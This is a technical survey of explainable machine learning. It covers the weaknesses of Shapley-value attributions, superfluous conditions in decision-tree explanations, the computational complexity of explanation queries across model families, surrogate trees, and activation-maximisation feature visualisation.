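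The credits can also depend on how the program built the tree. Suppose each bit is 1 half the time, the bits agree in 90% of cases, and the model outputs 1 only when both are 1. The two bits play identical roles, and for the input (1, 1), each gets a credit of 0.275 whether the method breaks the correlation or properly keeps it. But if the tree tests the first bit first, the path-dependent walk gives that bit 0.475 and the other 0.075. If the tree tests the second bit first, the credits are reversed, although every prediction is the same. Impurity importance had the same defect for the clinic's two trees.

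### What would happen if an input changed

A feature's credit can differ from the effect of changing that feature, though people often read it as that effect. In the model that outputs 1 only when both bits are 1, each bit has a credit of 0.375 for the input (1, 1), but changing either one lowers the output by 1. In a model that outputs 1 when at least one bit is 1, each bit has a credit of 0.125 for the same input, but changing only one of them leaves the output the same.

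A user can't always tell from a feature's credit even whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the prediction. For example, two models that predict risk from age alone may both give a 50-year-old a risk of 30% and have an average prediction of 20%. Age then gets a credit of 10 points in each, though risk may rise after 50 in one model and fall in the other. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general version of this result for methods, including SHAP, whose credits add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline and treat features separately when they don't interact. If the class of possible models is even mildly rich, there is no guarantee that a user of such credits will do better than random guessing about how the model responds to a change, unless there are strong extra assumptions about the data or the training.

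The reply is that Shapley values have a different purpose, which is to explain how this prediction came to differ from the average one. That is a reasonable defense of the definition, but it doesn't justify using the credits to tell a rejected applicant what to change. To find that out, one can run the model on the changed application, or draw an ICE curve for each feature of the application. The curves would still miss changes that work only in combination.

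The theorem allows credits to be useful when we know more about the model. In a linear model, for example, a feature's interventional credit is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. A person who knows the average can work out the weight from the credit, and with it the effect of any change to the feature.

### Which cases to compare with

The table of reference cases also shows that the credit each input gets depends on the baseline. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the two bits share the credit equally, but with (0, 1), the first bit gets all of it, even though the model and the input are the same. Similarly, a bank could give different main reasons for the same rejection depending on whether it compared the applicant with all applicants, with those it accepted, or with people of the same age.

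Defenders of Shapley values can answer that any explanation of a difference needs a baseline, and that the baseline should depend on the question. An applicant who wants to know why others got a loan should be compared with those others. This works if the bank states its baseline, because the credit assigned to each input is ambiguous without it. A bank that chooses the baseline after seeing the results could choose the explanation that makes it look best.

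### Irrelevant features with high scores

Marques-Silva objects that Shapley values can even rank features in the wrong order. In one of his examples, a model takes four bits as input, and all 16 inputs are equally likely. The model outputs 1 when the first two bits are both 1, and also for the inputs 1010 and 0111. It outputs 0 for the input 0011, where the Shapley values of the four bits are −0.125, −0.333, 0.083 and 0.

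The fourth bit has a score of zero but can help determine this output. If the second bit is 0 and the fourth is 1, the output is 0 whatever the other bits are, and neither value is enough alone. The only other minimal set of values that guarantees this output consists of the first two bits' values. The third bit has a higher score, but Marques-Silva calls it irrelevant because it is in neither set.

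The fourth bit scores zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel. If we know only the first bit, learning the fourth raises the expected output from 0.125 to 0.25. If we know only the second bit, learning the fourth lowers it from 0.125 to 0. A feature that makes a large difference in either direction can therefore get the same score as one that makes no difference.

*Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) gives the expected outputs for a small regression tree in which this cancellation is more striking. The tree predicts 0.5 for this case, and its average prediction is 0.8125. Once the first feature is known, the expected output is 0.5 whether or not either of the others is known. Yet the first feature's Shapley value is zero, because the changes from revealing it cancel over all six orders. Revealing it first lowers the expected output by 0.3125, while revealing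 it last raises it by 0.25. The other two features get −0.0625 and −0.25.

People who look at a ranking usually want to know which features mattered for the prediction, and they probably don't expect a feature that settles the expected output by itself to score zero. Marques-Silva's criticism therefore matters even if he judges the scores by a standard they were never meant to meet. He asks which facts guarantee the output, while Shapley values measure how facts shift an average. Knowing the third bit in his first example does shift the average, from 0.375 to 0.5.

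More recent tests suggest that these failures extend beyond logical puzzles. *Regional Explanations* (2026) evaluates Shapley values and LIME on problems where the features that matter for each case are known. Both methods could fail to identify those features, even when the features were independent and there was no estimation error. The paper's alternative, R-LOCO, groups cases into regions where the model is roughly additive and measures how much the error rises in each region when a feature is removed. R-LOCO depends on finding such regions, which the paper calls a key challenge.

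### Experiments with people

There is little evidence on whether Shapley values help people predict a model's output. The closest comparison is with LIME, which also gives each feature a positive or negative contribution. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, LIME helped people predict a model's output for new cases in tabular data, and also how the output would respond to a change. But *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) summarizes the same experiment as finding that, for text, none of the five kinds of explanation definitely helped people predict the output for new cases. These results may not apply to Shapley values, because LIME estimates the effect of small changes to a case, while a Shapley value compares the case with a baseline.

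People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for such tests. Hase and Bansal found that quality ratings didn't predict how much an explanation helped people anticipate the effect of a change. Many studies of SHAP still rely on opinions. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports that laypeople gave SHAP charts an average clarity rating of 1.55, which rose to 2.64 with a generic written explanation and to 3.28 with text adapted to the context. The text may have made the charts clearer, but the experiment was preliminary and didn't test readers' predictions. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) had ten novices and ten experts use partial dependence, permutation importance and a version of SHAP, and set out to measure usability and satisfaction.

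Experts have also found the charts hard to use. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what explanations European data-protection law requires, participants called a SHAP plot "somewhat useful", "uninformative" and "too difficult for me". Two thought such explanations might mislead people. But some participants thought the plots could help a customer contest a decision by showing where to inquire further, even if the customer didn't understand them.

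An explanation can also make people too willing to agree with a model. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 people, who were more likely to accept a model's recommendations when each came with an explanation, even when the recommendation was wrong. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a study in which explanations helped people judge whether a model's stock-price predictions were correct, but concludes that explanations' effects vary with the task, the type of explanation and the study design. A bank that wants its staff to catch a model's mistakes would have to test whether SHAP charts help them do so, using both cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong.

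## How do trees, ensembles and networks compare when asked for the same explanation?

A rejected loan applicant may ask which facts about them settled the decision. One precise answer is a sufficient reason. This is a set of input values that fixes the model's prediction whatever the other inputs are, and that would no longer fix it if we dropped any of them. If *f* is the model and *x* the input, the values of a set *S* of features fix the prediction when

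*f*(*x* on *S*, *z* elsewhere) = *f*(*x*) for every possible *z*

This definition doesn't depend on how the model works, so we can apply it to a tree, a forest or a network.

The obvious way to explain a tree's decision is to give the path it followed, but a path can include conditions that the decision doesn't depend on. Suppose a bank's tree first tests whether the applicant has a job, then tests for a guarantor on both branches. Applicants with a guarantor are always approved. Without one, applicants who have no job are rejected, and those with a job are approved only if they have savings. The path for an applicant with a job and a guarantor includes both conditions, although the guarantor alone is sufficient for approval. Izza and colleagues note the same flaw in the tennis tree, where the path for a humid, overcast day includes the humidity even though overcast days always lead to "play".

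A decision can also have several sufficient reasons. If the applicant with a job and a guarantor also has savings, "job and savings" is another sufficient reason, because those two facts lead to approval with or without a guarantor. The path this applicant follows does not include savings.

Testing for the guarantor first would shorten the path, but an applicant who gets the loan because of a job and savings would then follow the path "no guarantor, job, savings", in which "no guarantor" is superfluous. No tree for this rule can avoid superfluous conditions. The approving paths would have to be exactly "guarantor" and "job, savings", and an applicant with all three would have to follow both, but a tree sends each applicant down only one path. In general, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that a tree can be free of superfluous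 conditions only if non-overlapping minimal rules can express what it does. They argue that this is very unlikely in practice.

They also prove that there is no limit to how many superfluous conditions a path can have. Suppose an alarm should sound when at least one of 50 sensors trips. A tree that is always right has to test the sensors one after another until it finds one that has tripped or has tested them all. The longest path to an alarm therefore lists 49 quiet sensors and one that has tripped, though the tripped sensor is enough by itself to set off the alarm. This is true whatever order the tree tests the sensors in, and the path gets longer with more sensors.

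### Superfluous conditions in real trees

Izza and colleagues measured how common this is by training trees on dozens of public data sets with two programs, IAI, which is designed to produce readable trees, and ITI. On average, 32.1% of the paths in IAI's trees and 46.9% of those in ITI's had at least one superfluous condition. The share varied widely between data sets. In IAI's trees, it was 19 of 22 paths for car ratings but none of 61 for handwritten digits.

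Izza and colleagues checked 24 trees from textbooks and papers, and every one had at least one path with superfluous conditions. In the first figure of the book that introduced CART, Breiman's tree-growing program, two of the four paths have them. So do between 55% and 75% of the paths in four published trees from programs that search for the best small tree. This is to be expected, because those programs penalize leaves and not superfluous conditions.

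A program can easily remove the superfluous conditions from a path. It drops one condition and searches the tree for a leaf with a different prediction that an input could now reach. If it finds one, it puts the condition back. Otherwise it leaves the condition out. It then tries the next condition. For the applicant with a job and a guarantor, the program drops the job, because every path to a rejection requires "no guarantor". It keeps the guarantor, because an applicant without one could be rejected. The number of steps grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of features. For IAI's trees, the method took at most 0.4 seconds per tree, while training took between 4 seconds and 38 minutes.

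Explanations from deep trees can often be shortened a lot. On a thyroid disease data set, one path had 40 conditions, but conditions on five or six features were enough. The shortened explanation can depend on the order in which the program tries the conditions. One path with ten conditions contained 39 different sets that were each enough and couldn't be shortened further, so somebody has to choose which one to show.

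A defender of trees can reply that a path with unnecessary conditions is still correct and easy to follow. Izza and colleagues object to the length of trees' explanations, much as Marques-Silva does with rule lists, and they didn't test any readers.

Still, a person can apply the shorter reason to more cases. Three yes-or-no facts give eight possible kinds of applicant. "Job and guarantor" determines the decision for two of them, and "guarantor" alone determines it for four. The longer reason may also suggest to the applicant that they would have been refused the loan without the job. Izza and colleagues worry that a doctor who reads an explanation with unnecessary conditions could overlook the symptoms that matter for a diagnosis.

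A sufficient reason must hold for every combination of the other inputs, including impossible ones such as pregnant men, so it may contain a fact needed only to rule out cases that never occur. One version of Izza and colleagues' method lets an analyst add rules that exclude such cases.

### How hard is each request for a computer?

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare families of models by how hard it is to answer questions about a single decision. They cover decision diagrams (trees whose branches may merge again), linear classifiers and neural networks. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, extend the comparison to ensembles. Combined, their results for yes-or-no inputs are:

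| Request | Tree or diagram | Linear classifier | Ensemble of trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts settle the prediction? | fast | fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | fast | fast | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If we fix some inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

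The entries mean the following:

- Fast: the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.
- NP-complete: a program can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.
- coNP-complete: one counterexample quickly proves that the answer is "no", but nobody knows a short proof of "yes" that works in every case.
- Σ₂ᵖ-complete: most theorists believe the problem would stay hard even if a machine could solve every NP-complete problem instantly.
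- #P-complete: the task is to count solutions instead of finding one, which theorists believe to be harder still.

To check whether some facts are enough to determine a tree's prediction, a program looks for a leaf that fits those facts but gives a different prediction. For a linear classifier, it sets every other input to the value that most weakens the prediction and calculates the score once. In a network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so an input may have no single worst value. With 30 inputs left to vary, a program might have to try more than a billion combinations.

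The usual view that trees and linear models are easier to explain than networks therefore has some formal support. The table doesn't clearly favor trees over linear models, or the reverse. The smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for a linear classifier but hard to find for a tree. Suppose a bank approves anyone with at least 4 points and gives 4 for a guarantor, 2 for a job and 1 for savings. For an applicant with all three, a program can rank the facts by points and keep them in that order until they guarantee approval, which here takes only the guarantor. A tree has no such ranking, because the usefulness of one fact depends on which others we keep.

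Counting reverses the order, because it is easier for a tree than for a linear classifier. Each leaf of a tree covers a known share of the inputs, so a program only has to add up the shares. In the bank's tree, the three approving leaves cover 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 of the possible applicants, which adds up to 5/8. For a linear classifier, a program has to count how many combinations of weights reach the threshold. This is hard if the weights are long numbers, but fast if they are small whole numbers, as in scoring systems such as CHADS₂. Even with long weights, a program can quickly approximate the count well for a linear classifier, but under standard assumptions it can't do so for networks. Shapley credits follow the same pattern as counting, since they are fast to calculate for a tree and #P-complete for the yes-or-no output of a linear classifier, although the credits for its score are simple.

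Ensembles of trees have the same entries as neural networks in every row. Bassan and colleagues show that the requests stay hard even when no tree exceeds a fixed size. (That size must allow more than one question per tree, because a weighted vote of single-question trees on yes-or-no inputs is a linear classifier.) Reducing the number of trees makes several of the requests easier. Three trees with 32 leaves each can produce at most 32,768 combinations of leaves, and a program can check them all. With 100 such trees, the limit is about 10¹⁵⁰. By this measure, a few large trees are easier to explain than hundreds of small ones.

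Of the models in the table, a single linear model is the easiest to give a smallest sufficient reason for, but an ensemble of only two linear models is already hard to explain.

Other comparisons mostly give the usual ranking. Barceló and colleagues used a finer measure to compare networks of different depths. They found that, if a standard conjecture holds, the smallest change is harder to find for a certain kind of network with 36 layers than for one with 6. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) studies statements such as "you would have been rejected even if you had earned more", which are also easier to compute for decision diagrams and linear classifiers than for networks with several layers.

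These results all concern the worst case, and the problems can be much easier in practice. Marques-Silva points to the simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems, which can take exponential time in theory but hardly ever does. The results also describe how the work grows with the size of the model, so they don't apply to any one small model, such as the seven-weight tennis network, where anyone can check all the inputs by hand.

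They also don't measure how hard a model is for people to understand, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that they do. A computer can quickly answer three of the four requests even about the digit tree, which is far too large for a person to take in. Calculating a model's output is also fast for every family in the table. The table matters less directly for human prediction, because a short sufficient reason would let a person predict the model's output for every case that shares those facts, and for a large forest or network there may be no practical way to find one.

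### A readable copy

Any of these models can also be explained with a surrogate, a readable model that imitates the unreadable one. TREPAN, which Craven developed in the 1990s to turn neural networks into decision trees, works with any model that can classify new cases. An ordinary tree-growing program runs short of data as it divides the cases. With 1,000 records, ten rounds of even splits leave about one record per group. TREPAN avoids this by generating new cases that meet the conditions on the path so far and labelling them with the model.

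Its questions can also test whether at least *M* of *N* conditions hold, such as at least 3 of 5. An ordinary tree question is the special case with one condition.

In *Accuracy and Interpretability Trade-offs in Machine Learning Applied to Safer Gambling*, Sarkar, Weyde and colleagues (2016) tried TREPAN on records of online casino players in Ontario. The task was to identify players who had barred themselves from gambling for at least six months, which the researchers used as a sign of harm. A forest of 200 trees was 90% accurate, a neural network 84%, and a single tree grown directly from the data 76%. The forest would have filled 3,000 sheets of paper if printed, while the smaller TREPAN trees fit on one.

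The next table shows results for TREPAN trees with at most 20 questions. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the tree agrees with the model it imitates.

| Type of question | Copy of forest: accuracy | Copy of forest: fidelity | Copy of network: accuracy | Copy of network: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least *M* of *N* conditions | 83% | 83% | 80% | 85% |
| Any one of *N* conditions | 78% | 78% | 85% | 80% |
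| All of *N* conditions | 70% | 70% | 83% | 81% |
| One condition | 68% | 68% | 75% | 73% |

The copies were poor when they used ordinary one-condition questions. When Sarkar and colleagues allowed only five questions, accuracy fell to 51% for the copy of the forest and 47% for the copy of the network, about the same as guessing. Richer questions of the form "at least *M* of *N*" raised accuracy a lot, especially for the forest, but experts found the resulting trees hard to interpret. The copy of the network had few questions because each one was so complicated. One question involved 17 features. If passing such a question took any 8 of 17 conditions, 24,310 different sets of 8 would pass.

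These figures probably make the copies look better than they are. Sarkar and colleagues describe the accuracy of the TREPAN trees as agreement with the training data, but they tested the original models by cross-validation, on cases left out of training. That may also be why accuracy and fidelity are identical for the forest, since a forest of full-depth trees reproduces nearly all of its training labels. (Their text gives a fidelity of only 80% to 81% for the first type of question.)

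Fidelity can also look high because both models are usually right. If a network with 84% accuracy and a tree with 75% made unrelated mistakes on a two-class problem, they would still agree in 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.25 = 67% of cases. The one-condition copy of the network agreed with it in 73%, so it had captured little of what was particular to that network. The 85% in the first row is more convincing, because unrelated mistakes would give about 70%, but that copy would still mispredict the network's output in about one case in seven.

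The company could avoid this problem by discarding the original and making its decisions with the copy. The copy's accuracy would then matter, but not its fidelity to the original. There seems to be some demand for this. In a poll at an industry conference, 70% of respondents preferred a fully understandable method with 75% accuracy to an opaque one with 90%.

### An exact copy

A single decision tree can also copy a forest exactly. In 2020, Vidal and Schiffer proposed born-again trees, which are trees of the smallest possible size that give the same prediction as a forest for every possible input, so their fidelity is 100% and their accuracy is the same as the forest's.

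This is possible because a forest uses only a limited number of thresholds, which cut the space of inputs into boxes. Within each box, every tree in the forest gives a constant answer. The program searches for the smallest tree that gives the forest's answer in every box, using some of the same shortcuts as the search for the best tree on past data. But the number of boxes grows quickly, and ten features with three thresholds each make more than a million.

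The copy can also be far too large to read. Suppose a forest has 101 trees, each of which tests a different yes-or-no feature and votes "yes" if the feature is present. A path in the copy can end in "yes" only after 51 features have tested as present, because until then the remaining votes could change the result. The same is true for "no" and absent features. So each leaf covers at most one in 2⁵¹ of the possible inputs, and the copy needs at least 2⁵¹ leaves, or about 2.3 quadrillion.

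A person could easily predict this forest's output by checking whether at least 51 of the 101 features are present. TREPAN could write that rule as one question. An ordinary tree that copied the forest exactly would be much harder to understand. Forests whose trees share a few features can have much smaller copies, so whether an exact copy helps depends on the forest. An analyst could also remove branches that no real case reaches, but the copy would then no longer be exact for unusual inputs.

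### Do forests and networks pick out the same features?

The choice between a random forest and a neural network would matter less to an organization if both gave the same explanations. In *Comparing Explanations between Random Forests and Artificial Neural Networks*, Harris and Grzes (2019) tested whether they do, using simulated data and five real data sets. For each of 100 cases per data set, they trained models on all the other cases, then explained that case by ranking the features by importance.

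For the forests, they counted how often each feature appeared on the paths the case followed through the trees. For the networks, which had a single layer between input and output, they used two methods. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the outputs change when each input changes slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the units according to how much each one contributed.

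How well the rankings agreed depended largely on the data set. For white wine, every method identified the two features that experts considered important, one of which was alcohol content. For a glaucoma data set with 66 features and only 170 patients, the forests' full rankings had little in common with the networks'. The rankings agreed much more when Harris and Grzes compared only each method's top five features, probably because most of the 66 features hardly mattered and their order was close to random. On a data set about abalone, a kind of shellfish, the methods agreed on most of the ranks even though all the models were only about 55% accurate.

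The simulations showed how the methods themselves affect the rankings. When the labels were random, the forests still favored some features, because every tree has to test some feature first. The network methods correctly treated the features as about equal in the two smaller simulations. When only one feature mattered, the forests identified it easily, but relevance propagation had difficulty. On a related task with ten features of increasing importance, relevance propagation ranked them roughly correctly only after Harris and Grzes increased the data to 250,000 cases and enlarged the network.

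A difference between a forest's feature ranking and a network's doesn't prove that the models use different features, because two explanation methods can disagree about the same network. On data about eye disease in diabetics, relevance propagation missed two of the three features that the other methods agreed were most important, while sensitivity analysis of the same network largely agreed with the forests.

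Identical feature rankings also would not show that two models behave alike. Suppose one model outputs 1 only when both of two bits are 1, and another outputs 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. Both models depend on the same two features, but their outputs differ for three of the four possible inputs.

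## How does activation maximisation make a picture of a unit?

Ranking the inputs does little to explain a network that processes images, because its inputs are pixels. Researchers therefore often try to find out what each unit inside the network responds to.

The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain angles and positions. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes two ways to do the same for a unit in a network. The first is to run a large collection of real images through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most, called its natural exemplars. These can be ambiguous, because if the top image shows a bird on a branch, the unit might respond to the bird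 or to the branch. The collection may also lack the images that would activate the unit most strongly.

Activation maximisation searches for an image that makes a unit's activation as large as possible. The resulting synthetic image is called a feature visualisation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in 2009 for networks with few layers.

### Climbing from random noise

Let *a*(*x*) be the unit's activation for an image *x*, and *R*(*x*) a penalty for images that look unnatural in some way. The program looks for

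*x*\* = the *x* with the largest *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It starts with an image of random noise. For every pixel value, it calculates how fast the activation would rise if that value increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. The program then changes all the values a little in the direction that raises the total:

new *x* = *x* + η · [gradient of *a* at *x* − λ · gradient of *R* at *x*]

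Here η sets the size of the step. The calculation is the same kind used to train a network, except that it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. The program repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows one unit's picture at steps 0, 4, 48 and 2,048.

A unit with two inputs and no layers before it is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose its weights are 3 and 4:

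*a*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂

The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so without a constraint the activation would grow forever. Suppose the input's length can be at most 1, so *x*₁² + *x*₂² ≤ 1. From a random start at (−0.5, 0.2), where the activation is −0.7, a step with η = 0.1 leads to (−0.2, 0.6), where it is 1.8. The next step leads to (0.1, 1.0), slightly outside the limit, so the program shrinks the input back to length 1, and the activation is now about 4.3. Further steps approach (0.6, 0.8), where it is 5. There, another step along (3, 4) only makes the input longer, and shrinking it undoes the step.

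The best input is the weight vector divided by its own length. A penalty can replace the limit. If *R*(*x*) is *x*₁² + *x*₂² and λ is 2.5, the best input is again (0.6, 0.8), and if λ is 5, it is (0.3, 0.4). The limit or penalty affects only the length of the best input, because its direction depends on the unit.

The picture fully describes this unit. The best input of length 1 is (0.6, 0.8), which gives an activation of 5. Multiplying the two recovers the weights, (3, 4), and these predict the output for any other input. For example, the output for (1, 0) is 3.

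Units deeper in a network don't have such a formula, because their gradient changes from place to place. Consider

*a*(*x*) = max(0, 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂) + max(0, −6*x*₁ − 8*x*₂)

Only one of the two parts can be active at a time, and each has its own weights. Starting from (0.5, 0.2), the program climbs to (0.6, 0.8) and stops at an activation of 5, so it never finds (−0.6, −0.8), where the activation is 10. A deep unit can depend on thousands of parts that switch on and off, and every combination can have its own gradient. The program therefore finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest. Nguyen and colleagues note that different random starts often lead to similar pictures in practice, but this doesn't rule out other peaks.

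### Choosing what to maximise

The target can be a single unit at a single position, but *Feature Visualization* also lists a channel across the whole image, a whole layer, and a class's output, either as a raw score or as a probability. The choice between score and probability matters because a class's probability also depends on the scores of all the other classes.

In a network with only two classes, hartebeest and impala (both antelopes), an image with scores of 10 for hartebeest and 12 for impala gives hartebeest a probability of only 12%. An image with scores of 3 and −5 gives it more than 99.9%, despite the much lower hartebeest score. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) use raw scores in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* because a class can have a high probability without a high score. Nguyen and colleagues prefer pictures that activate the chosen unit more than its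 neighbors, because a picture made from the hartebeest score alone is likely to activate the impala unit strongly too. Raw scores are better for finding what activates a unit, but probabilities are better when the aim is to find what distinguishes it from the others.

### Why the raw result looks like noise

Without a penalty, the search usually produces an image that a person can't recognize. Nguyen and colleagues show one for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an image classifier. The network labels it a bell pepper, but it looks like colored static.

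One reason is that an image contains many numbers, and the program can change each of them separately. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If changing any one of them by 1 in the right direction raised the activation by 0.01, changing all of them by 0.01 would raise it by about 15. The change to each pixel would be too small to see, and the pattern across neighboring pixels wouldn't have to look like anything.

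Zhu and Cangelosi add that the gradient often has large high-frequency components. Any image is a sum of waves. Low frequencies are broad changes between light and dark, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, but networks are also sensitive to small high-frequency changes. If the search starts from a real image instead of noise, it can produce an adversarial example, such as a barely changed picture of a school bus that the network labels an ostrich.

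The static shows something true about the network, because the unit does respond to it, but it doesn't help a person predict how the unit will respond to a photograph. Most later work has therefore tried to limit the search to images that people can interpret.

### Penalties and random shifts

Some penalties discourage extremely bright or dark pixels. Others discourage roughness, often measured by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. A four-pixel example shows what such a penalty can do. Suppose each pixel ranges from 0 (dark) to 1 (light), and a unit detects fine stripes:

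*a*(*x*) = *x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₄

The stripe detector's activation is highest, at 2, for the image light, dark, light, dark. This image has a total variation of 3, so with λ = 0.7 its score is 2 − 2.1 = −0.1. The image light, dark, dark, dark has an activation of only 1, but its total variation is also 1, so it scores 0.3. No other image scores higher, so maximising the score with this penalty produces a picture without the stripes that the unit detects.

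Blurring the image after each step causes a similar problem. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, point out that it removes real edges along with the noise. Blurring the gradient instead is gentler, because fine detail can still build up if the gradient keeps adding it.

Another approach is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that the program looks for an image with a high average activation over these changes. Noise that depends on the exact position of every pixel has a low average, while a dog's face is still a dog's face after a small shift. But this method also rejects the stripe detector's best image. Shifting that image by one pixel, with the pixel that drops off one end returning at the other, changes the activation from 2 to −2, so the average is zero.

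These constraints mostly affect small patches of the image, so a picture for "bell pepper" may still contain scattered pieces of several peppers. Nguyen and colleagues raise two possible explanations. The network may have learned only the shiny green skin and never the shape of a whole pepper, or adding another patch of skin may be the easiest way to raise the activation when the program can change every pixel separately. The picture doesn't show which explanation is right.

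### Adjusting waves instead of pixels

Olah and colleagues had the program adjust the strengths of the waves that make up the image, after scaling up the low frequencies. If *z* is the list of adjustable numbers, *w* the scaling factors and *F*⁻¹ the operation that turns waves into pixels, the image is

*x* = *F*⁻¹(*w* · *z*)

This permits the same images as before, as long as no factor is zero, but changes the route the search takes. Suppose a broad wave has a factor of 10 and a fine one a factor of 1, and the activation is equally sensitive to both. Changing the broad wave's number has ten times the effect on the image, so its gradient is ten times as large and the program changes that number by ten times as much. The factor then multiplies this change by ten again, so the broad wave grows 100 times as fast as the fine one, and the search can reach a high activation before much fine noise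 has built up.

Zhu and Cangelosi describe a version without the scaling factors. In the simple update they give, rewriting the image as unscaled waves changes only the size of the steps, so it can't explain the reduction in noise that they credit to it. Their random shifts, rotations and changes of scale probably contribute more to reducing it.

According to Fel and colleagues, Olah's method works on older networks such as VGG with about a dozen kinds of random transformation, but fails on newer ones no matter how many are used. They tested its pictures of 1,000 classes for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, and found that on average they had far more high-frequency content than natural images. Zhu and Cangelosi are more positive, reporting recognizable red-and-black spots for "ladybug" in all four of their networks, including a vision transformer,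 though the transformer's pictures were more diffuse. Their report relies on their own descriptions of the pictures, so it is hard to say how much the two papers disagree.

### Letting another network draw

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues took a different approach. They trained a second network, a generator, to turn a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The program then adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels. If *G* is the generator and *h* the list, it looks for

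*h*\* = the *h* with the largest *a*(*G*(*h*)) − λ*R*(*h*)

At each step, the method works back from the unit through the network under study, and then through the generator, to calculate how each of the generator's 4,096 input numbers should change. Each number affects many pixels, so the image changes in a coordinated way. The pictures had more natural colors and more realistic overall shapes than earlier ones, but they varied little and resembled the unit's natural exemplars.

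A generator trained on real photographs has learned how objects usually look. If it draws a whole pepper, the unit may respond to whole peppers, or only to shiny green skin, with the generator adding the rest. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the unit's contribution to the picture from the generator's.

### Fixing the strength of every wave

Fel and colleagues' own method, MACO, avoids using a second network. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their averages over a large set of natural images and lets the program adjust only the phases:

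*x* = *F*⁻¹(*r* · e^(*i*φ))

where *r* holds the fixed magnitudes and φ the phases. This halves the number of values to adjust and makes it impossible for high frequencies to take over. Fel and colleagues chose phases because experiments have found that people are more sensitive to them than to magnitudes when recognizing objects. They still needed two random changes at each step, cropping and added noise.

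They tested MACO on 500 classes in each of three recent networks. By their measure, its pictures were closer to real images of the class than those made by Olah's method. Other classifiers also recognized MACO's pictures more often. For pictures made from ResNetV2, six other classifiers named the intended class in 82% to 97% of cases, compared with 20% to 64% for Olah's method. So the pictures don't just reflect quirks of one network, but for the same reason they may show little that is particular to the network under study.

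For one of the networks, the vision transformer FlexiViT, Fel and colleagues removed parts of each method to see what they contributed:

| Method | Distance from real images | Score for the class |
|---|---|---|
| MACO, without its transparency mask | 617.9 | 5.05 |
| Also without random crops | 680.1 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707.3 | 11.7 |
| Olah's method | 673.3 | 3.22 |
| Olah's method without random transformations | 735.9 | 12.4 |

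In both methods, the less natural pictures activated the class more. But MACO's pictures were both more natural and more activating than those from Olah's full method.

MACO's constraint also adds irrelevant content to the picture, because every wave has to appear at its average natural strength, including broad waves that have no effect on the unit. The search leaves these waves roughly where the random start put them. The transparency mask is meant to hide such content by fading out the parts of the image that didn't have large gradients during the search. MACO also can't draw fine stripes any stronger than they are in the average photograph, even for a unit that responds to very strong ones.

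*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes MACO as over-constrained when the search starts from a real photograph and keeps that photograph's magnitudes. MACO's pictures were slightly noisier and had less contrast than those from the ordinary wave method. Fel and colleagues themselves warn that a realistic picture isn't necessarily a good explanation, and that showing what a unit responds to may require an image unlike any natural one.

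### The unit or the constraint?

A stronger constraint generally makes the picture clearer but makes it harder to tell which parts are due to the unit. Static from an unconstrained search is due to the network alone, whereas almost everything that makes a picture from a generator look like a photograph could come from the generator.

One control is to repeat the procedure, with the same constraint, on an untrained copy of the network, whose weights are still random. Features that appear in both networks' pictures needn't have come from training. In the linear example, an untrained unit might have weights of −2 and 1, and its picture would be (−0.89, 0.45), which is its random weights rescaled. If an untrained linear unit took images as input, its picture would be static, which a roughness penalty would turn into soft blobs. Eyes or letters in a trained unit's picture would therefore be evidence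 that it had learned to detect them, but soft blobs would not. With a generator, even an untrained unit's picture would probably look like a photograph.

This control can show features that a constraint adds to a picture, but not features it removes. The roughness penalty that erased the stripes from the trained unit's picture would also smooth an untrained unit's picture, so comparing the two would not show that the stripes were missing. To find that out, an analyst has to compare pictures of the same unit made under different constraints.

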